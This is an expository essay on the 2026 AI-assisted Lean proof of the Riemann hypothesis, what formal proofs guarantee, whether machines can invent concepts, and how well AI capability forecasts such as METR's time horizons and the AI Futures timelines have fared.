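Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. About 25 per cent of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8 per cent of those up to a million. A formula gives a good estimate of how many primes lie below any number, though the true count is sometimes higher and sometimes lower. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the size of these errors to the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers. Each complex number has two parts, so mathematicians picture it as a point on a map. Riemann hypothesized that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on one vertical line. Mathematicians had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but one more zero off the line would refute the hypothesis.

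On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean code with a four-page note. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, by his own account, Alpöge directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

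Alpöge's note attributes one step of the argument to Claude. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn certain highly symmetrical functions into functions of another kind. Claude suggested making the number of lifts in the chain the square root of X, a quantity in the argument. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this detail alone does not show how significant the method is. In a newspaper report that Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reprints, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the collaboration to a skilful jockey riding a very fast horse.

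The written argument is about 60,000 pages long, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, and Alpöge expects most of that to turn out to be unnecessary. Alpöge had earlier given a figure of more than 250,000 pages, but later said that was a joke. Reading the code at one line per second, without sleep, would take more than six months. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explaining the methods, but in early December nobody fully understood the proof, so for now it belongs with the chess tables as a result that no person can follow.

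A person may also have solved the same problem. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. It has fewer than 1,000 pages and takes a completely different approach. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called it credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was not fit for submission.

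Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the most difficult mental endeavour. This reasonably describes the race for a finished proof. But Masullo's proof, if it holds up, would show that the Riemann hypothesis was always within the range of problems people could solve; otherwise, whether people could have solved it remains an open question.

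### What a formal proof guarantees

Long proofs were hard to check even before AI systems wrote them. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that spheres cannot be stacked more tightly than greengrocers stack oranges. After four years, twelve referees for *Annals of Mathematics* would say only that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta...*. Hales therefore started a project to write a formal proof, which took from 2003 to 2014. Quanta Magazine (2021) reported that Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, was unsure about one of his proofs because it had so many parts. Lean users checked it for him.

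The proof assistant Lean relies on a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from a few basic rules. The same rules apply whether the step came from a Fields medallist or a language model. People can therefore accept a proof that they could not have found and cannot read.

The proof checker Lean confirms only the exact statement someone typed in. Suppose a programmer wants to state that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. He writes that for every number n there is a prime p such that p + 2 is also prime, but forgets to require that p be larger than n. A machine can prove this statement with just 3 and 5, and Lean will correctly accept the proof, though it doesn't answer the question he meant to ask.

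Alpöge's proof passed a careful check for this error. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled his code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the result. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Using extra checkers was sensible because Trail of Bits, in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), had recently described a Lean bug, now patched, that let a false proof through.

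The Clay Institute awards its prize only after a solution has been in print for at least two years and has won general acceptance, so Alpöge could not receive the money before late 2028. The institute's president said that it had written the rules before AI and had not decided how to apply them.

A formal proof may also fail to match the explanation published with it. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the argument in its paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs. If so, mathematicians who study the paper are not studying the proof that Lean checked.

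Writing a formal proof of a known theorem is different from solving an open problem. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, in 129 pages that took months to verify, so mathematicians already knew that it was true and why. In 2026 Claude produced a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely autonomously, according to Anthropic. It wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it in 11 days* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who holds a five-year grant for the same task, compiled the code himself and said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

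Mathematicians now know only that the Riemann hypothesis is true. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share, understand and gain insight from, so they do not count Alpöge's code as one. Eugenia Cheng makes a similar point in a column quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* She compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great achievement but not mountaineering. The comparison works if the problem was for people to understand the primes. But some people wanted to know whether the hypothesis is true because many published results assume it, and Alpöge's code is enough for that purpose.

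### Who poses the problems

Many mathematicians think machines still don't do the more important half of mathematics, which is inventing concepts and asking good questions. Sergiu Klainerman, who has worked for years on the stability of black holes, defends this view in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). He says that famous open problems suit AI because people have already formulated the questions, developed the concepts and published many methods it can use.

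Klainerman's best example is the search for a formula for equations of the fifth degree, which led to group theory. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots exists, and Évariste Galois then explained why. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's ideas became fundamental to algebra. Klainerman accepts that machines can settle questions as Abel did, but thinks their recent proofs do not show that they can invent theories as Galois did. Training adjusts a system to raise some score, and he asks what score could have led anyone to calculus or quantum mechanics.

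Practical inventions can also depend on asking the right question. In Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"*, a mathematician gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer scans. Its inventors first had to suspect that so little data might be enough, and he believes current AI would not have known to ask whether it was.

Aenugu suggests that machines may lack a reason to invent concepts. People get bored and run out of memory, which pushes them to find shorter ways of thinking, while a machine can keep calculating. The 60,000 pages behind Alpöge's code are consistent with this. Aenugu also cites an experiment in which the language model GPT-2 failed to invent the concept of zero, though it learned the concept quickly from a few examples. But GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by present standards, so its failure is poor evidence about the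 systems of 2026.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted in July that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics, and would propose new conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. Klainerman calls the prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians. That effect is a reason to be careful about making the prediction, but it isn't evidence that the prediction is false.

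Machines already pose small problems for themselves. A system that writes a long proof has to decide which intermediate theorems to try, and in its work on Fermat's Last Theorem, Claude proved about 800 that it did not use. People had set the goal, and Claude must have got the idea for many of these theorems from Wiles's proof. But people also form many of their concepts while working on problems set by others, as Galois did.

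Aenugu's theory partly answers Klainerman's question about the score. She proposes that a new concept is worth inventing when it saves more work than it takes to find. Suppose fifty theorems each need a 1,000-page proof, for a total of 50,000 pages. If a new concept takes 5,000 pages to develop and shortens each proof to 200 pages, the total falls to 15,000. Developers could reward a system for that saving, but the reward would count only theorems already on the list. A concept that was mainly useful for questions nobody had asked yet would score badly.

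Mathematicians may also need years to recognise a good concept. Galois died in 1832, and his main paper did not appear in print until 1846. The Lean and Mathlib communities expect to find new ideas in Alpöge's proof, and nobody could have judged the value of those ideas within a few weeks.

A machine can easily go beyond the problems people have addressed. For example, it can add two random thousand-digit numbers, a sum that almost certainly nobody has ever considered, but this is unimpressive. It would be more convincing if a machine, without being told to, generated a question about a new kind of object, and its answer helped people with something they already cared about, such as shortening a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to 300 pages. That would show that a machine can find worthwhile questions that people had missed.

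Showing that a machine had solved a problem people could not solve would require a long and serious effort to understand its solution, and that effort would have to fail. Terence Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove a theorem and more for what he calls digestion, which includes explaining a result and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Trying to digest the Riemann proof should help mathematicians find out whether it is beyond human understanding or just too long.

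## Whether future machine capability can be foreseen

Mathematicians expected the Navier–Stokes problem to be the next Millennium problem solved, and some of them knew the strategy that OpenAI's agents later built on. They could not predict from this that the answer would come in September 2026, or what the vortex would look like. Forecasting whether, when and how machines will solve a problem requires different knowledge in each case.

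### Popper's argument

In 1957, the year of Simon's speech, Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. For example, a mathematician in 1800 could not have predicted how Galois would explain the lack of a general formula for fifth-degree equations without describing groups, and mathematicians would then have had the idea in 1800. Popper thought that neither scientists nor calculating machines can predict their own future discoveries, because anyone or anything that worked out a discovery in advance would already have made it.

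If solving a problem needs a new idea, this rules out a full prediction of how someone will solve it, but not a prediction that someone will. The mathematician could have bet in 1800 that somebody would settle the question within fifty years, and won without knowing any group theory. Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, but not predictions of events that depend on new knowledge. Bets like this are useful forecasts if they come true more often than chance, even though Popper's defenders could call them guesses.

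Dates are harder to predict. Nobody can calculate when someone will have a new idea, but a forecaster can count how many similar problems people have solved per decade, much as an insurer estimates the number of fires without knowing which houses will burn. The estimate will be poor if the problem turns out to need an unusual idea.

Popper's argument is strongest for problems that nobody has posed. As Dominitz and Manski explain, decision theory requires a decision-maker to list the possible states of the world in advance, so it deals with "known unknowns". A problem that requires a concept nobody has formed cannot be on the list. A forecaster can predict that machines will solve problems people have never thought of, but cannot give an example.

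### Predicting a win without the moves

Vinge ran into a version of this difficulty as a novelist, because a writer cannot invent the plans of a character much cleverer than himself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, pointed out that the character's success may still be easy to predict. Chess ratings show how. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the usual formula for her expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

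expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a 400-point advantage, her expected score per game is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, her opponent should expect her to score about 91 points. The formula doesn't include the position on the board, so it doesn't help him predict her next move. If he could always predict her moves, he could play them himself and would be as strong as she is.

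A stronger player's moves surprise her opponent because they are better than the ones he thought of, which is also why he can expect to lose. Someone who picks legal moves by rolling dice is also unpredictable, but will almost certainly lose.

The prediction works because the ratings summarise many earlier games of the same kind, and because it is possible to win at chess. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can always draw, so even the most intelligent opponent could not beat her. Similarly, confidence in a machine's ability is not enough to predict that it will prove a conjecture, because the conjecture may be false. The forecaster also needs to know something about the problem, and an open problem has no past results comparable to the games behind a chess rating.

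### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, claims to have proved in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) that superintelligence is unpredictable. He argues that a person who could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can predict its decisions.

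The proof only rules out predicting *every* decision a superintelligence makes, and people may be able to predict many of them. Any beginner can predict that a chess champion whose queen has just been taken will recapture if she can do so safely. A person might even predict everything a superintelligence did at one simple task, such as noughts and crosses, since matching the machine at that game would not make him as smart as the machine in general.

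Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, under which no method can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a particular way. Like the halting problem, the theorem doesn't rule out settling individual cases. He concedes that statistical predictions can do better than chance, and that the developers of Deep Blue and of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, knew their machines would try to win. So his argument, like the chess example, establishes roughly that people may predict that a more intelligent machine will reach its goal but cannot reliably predict how.

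Some of the writers he surveys think people can predict quite a lot. Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out possibilities. Contributors to the website Arbital say, for example, that even an arbitrarily clever agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. But they also describe machines that win by using facts people do not know, with strategies that people would not recognise as winning even if they saw them in advance. Someone in the tenth century who listed everything an army might do would have left out aerial bombing. A forecaster may not know which outcomes are possible for such machines, and so may be unable to predict even that they will solve a given problem.

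### Smooth trends and sudden abilities

Researchers can very accurately predict a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text during training. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as developers use more computing power, dropping by about 11 per cent with each tenfold increase. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

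The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so nobody can tell from it which problems a model will be able to solve. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

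Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits and the model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will answer about one sum in a thousand correctly. At 70 per cent per digit it gets about 3 per cent of the sums right, at 90 per cent about 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent about 90 per cent. The model's accuracy per digit improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two ways of scoring, both all-or-nothing.

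This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs the correct sum gets no benefit from nine correct digits. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues also found tasks on which models stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a certain value, even when scored with a smoother measure. A forecaster who knew that value could use the loss to predict when the ability would appear, but so far researchers have mostly found such values after the ability had already appeared.

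By 2026 the loss had become less informative about the strongest models, because so much of their ability comes from reinforcement learning. OpenAI still thinks it is worth tracking. Zvi reports in the newsletter *AI #196* that the company recently published how its models' perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, has improved and proposed using it to help pace development. A model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options.

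The dispute about emergence has also widened to all measures of capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that none of them has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. Without equal units, nobody can say whether a model's improvement is large or small. Ordinary tests also stop measuring improvement once models answer nearly everything correctly. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that nobody can forecast future models' scores on a test that would challenge them, because nobody has written that test yet.

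### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a scale that could cover models of very different ability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length, in human working time, of tasks that it completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The model itself usually takes much less time.

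The method appears in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays people with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses the geometric mean, so if one person takes an hour and another four, the task counts as two hours long. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of the human time. If h is the horizon and t is the length of a task, the curve has the form

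odds of success = (h/t)^k,

where k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes. The horizon at 80 per cent success was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported when the model came out. Odds of four to one at 25 minutes make k about 0.8, so the curve predicts that GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about 26 per cent of the time.

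GPT-5's chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model's time horizon is therefore a poor guide to which problems it can solve.

METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on more tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, calculated that horizons were now growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets.

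Nobody can tell from the trend alone when it will slow down. After four periods, a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every period reaches 16, while one that starts the same way but levels off towards 1,000 reaches 15.8. After ten periods, they are at 1,024 and about 506. METR says that the early part of a levelling curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can imply very different ceilings. Extrapolating therefore means making an assumption about missing data, and it is subject to Dominitz and Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less trust.

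The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks which take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks which take two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would seem to improve suddenly as its horizon rose from two minutes to 30, as it does on sums with ten digits.

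The human times are uncertain too. METR leaves failed attempts out of its averages, and ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including them would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual differences between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that changes all the horizons by the same factor does not affect how fast they grow. The analysis could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which would also distort the trend.

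### Tasks that no person can do

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. On 20 November, it published a new measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, but that these times are METR's estimates.

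METR could in principle check such an estimate by paying someone to work for a year, but not if the task is one that no person can complete, because there would be no successful times to average. ErnestScribbler notes that METR already uses a rough estimate for tasks where every human attempt failed. That may be reasonable if another week would have been enough, but any number of hours would be wrong for a problem that people could never solve, however long they worked.

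The scale also leaves out problems that are too large for people but easy to divide. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. By the same rule, searching six billion web pages counts as a very short task done many times. The rule is sensible for measuring difficulty, but it excludes some of the clearest cases of problems that machines solve and people in practice cannot.

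It would be hard to assign a human time to proving the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude have done. Mathematicians had tried since 1859, but METR's method would exclude everyone who failed, leaving no time to measure unless Masullo's proof turns out to be correct. In that case, his 12 years would come to about 24,000 hours, at 2,000 hours a year. The length of Alpöge and Claude's proof doesn't help, because according to Zvi, Anthropic has used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. An estimate based on how long a person would take to write the proof would have fallen by a factor of more than 200, although the hypothesis had not become any easier to prove.

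A horizon measured in human hours could not show whether a machine's problem-solving range equals that of people or exceeds it. A machine that succeeded at least half the time on every task people can complete, however long, would have an infinite horizon, whether or not it also solved problems no person could solve.

METR's November tests also included tasks that people grade by judgement. Models designed new evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is good evidence that the models were weak at these tasks. But human ability again limits what the test can detect, because the staff would miss an evaluation that was useful for reasons they could not recognise.

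### How recent forecasts fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, held a tournament for experts and for superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting on other subjects. Superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups had been too cautious about other tests as well, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the miss. The institute found that, across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

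Users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, have been predicting since 2020 when the first general AI system will arrive. To count, a system must meet a demanding standard, which includes assembling a complicated model car. The typical forecast was several decades away in 2020 and about 2031 at the start of 2025, but by the end of 2025 it had moved later, to about 2033. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but the long movement towards earlier dates suggests a bias, because forecasters who had fully accounted for the evidence would not keep revising in the same direction.

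The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, had AI taking over most AI research during 2027. By August that looked too fast. In a discussion that tdo started, one commenter pointed out that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people 25 minutes with 80 per cent reliability, while the scenario's curve showed about four hours by the end of the year. Another noted that models scored 75 per cent on a programming test, while the scenario had them reaching 85 per cent by the end of August.

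By the end of 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thought an automated coder would most likely arrive in late 2029. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using it. In April 2026 he moved the date forward to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that horizons were doubling faster than expected. A new model had also impressed him, and he had lowered his estimate of the 80 per cent horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

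On 5 November METR published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. That estimate implies that AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had implied a less than 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

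In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much earlier. They now think that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. Its methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, and several rely on the same few months of data.

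Others had also expected slower progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi still puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at less than 50 per cent. He notes that small changes in the rate of an exponential process can greatly change the timing of events.

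Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that most of these forecasts are much too fast, because AI does far worse in real work than in tests. His best evidence is OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which estimates that the company's agents succeeded on 23 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These agents succeed about half the time on three-hour tasks, whereas METR put that length at 16 hours or more for an earlier model. METR partly explains the gap by noting that its tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that AI does worse on messier tasks.

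Naam's evidence is compatible with METR's finding about Anthropic, because an unreliable assistant can still speed up research. Suppose an agent attempts all of a researcher's four-hour tasks and succeeds at half. If she spends half an hour checking each result and does the failed tasks herself, the average task takes her 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours, so she works 1.6 times as fast. Forecasters would underestimate this speedup if they looked only at the agent's failures, but test scores alone would lead them to expect machines to replace her too soon.

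A forecast can also change what it predicts. Popper called this the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father brought about a prophecy by trying to prevent it. The AI Futures group published its November forecast partly to persuade companies to pause. If they do, fully automated research may not arrive in 2027, even if it otherwise would have. This effect applies especially to predicted dates, since a pause can delay a machine's solution to a problem without making the problem unsolvable.

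### Human ability as a bound and as a milestone

The superforecasters of 2022 mostly expected machines to pass difficult tests later than they did. Forecasters who extrapolated from such tests to ordinary work, as Simon did from his programs, have tended to expect too much too soon. The AI Futures group erred in both directions within fifteen months, which suggests that no simple correction, such as adding five years to every date, would have made the forecasts reliable.

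Human ability has been a poor guide to the limits of machine ability in subjects with an independent test of success. Chess programs kept improving after they beat the world champion, and AlphaGo Zero became much stronger than the best human Go players. A forecaster who expected progress to level off near the human standard would have been wrong about both games. Such a plateau is more plausible when machines imitate people, or when people have to judge the results, as with METR's new evaluations. Even then, the limit may apply only to a particular method of training.

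Human ability has worked well as a milestone for single tests. An olympiad gold medal was a well-known standard, so forecasters could estimate the probability that a machine would reach it and later check their forecasts. Human ability has worked less well as a milestone for general ability, because machines reach the human standard at different times in different subjects. The AI Futures group deals with this by asking when a company would rather keep its machines than its staff. That question is clearer, but the answer depends on wages and trust as well as on what machines can solve.

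These milestones also concern work that people already do. A machine could reach all of them without solving any problem that people could not solve, so even perfect forecasts of them would not settle whether machines will be able to solve problems that people cannot. A forecast about that would have to concern a different event, such as a machine proving, by 2035, a theorem whose central definition no expert can learn to use after five years of trying.
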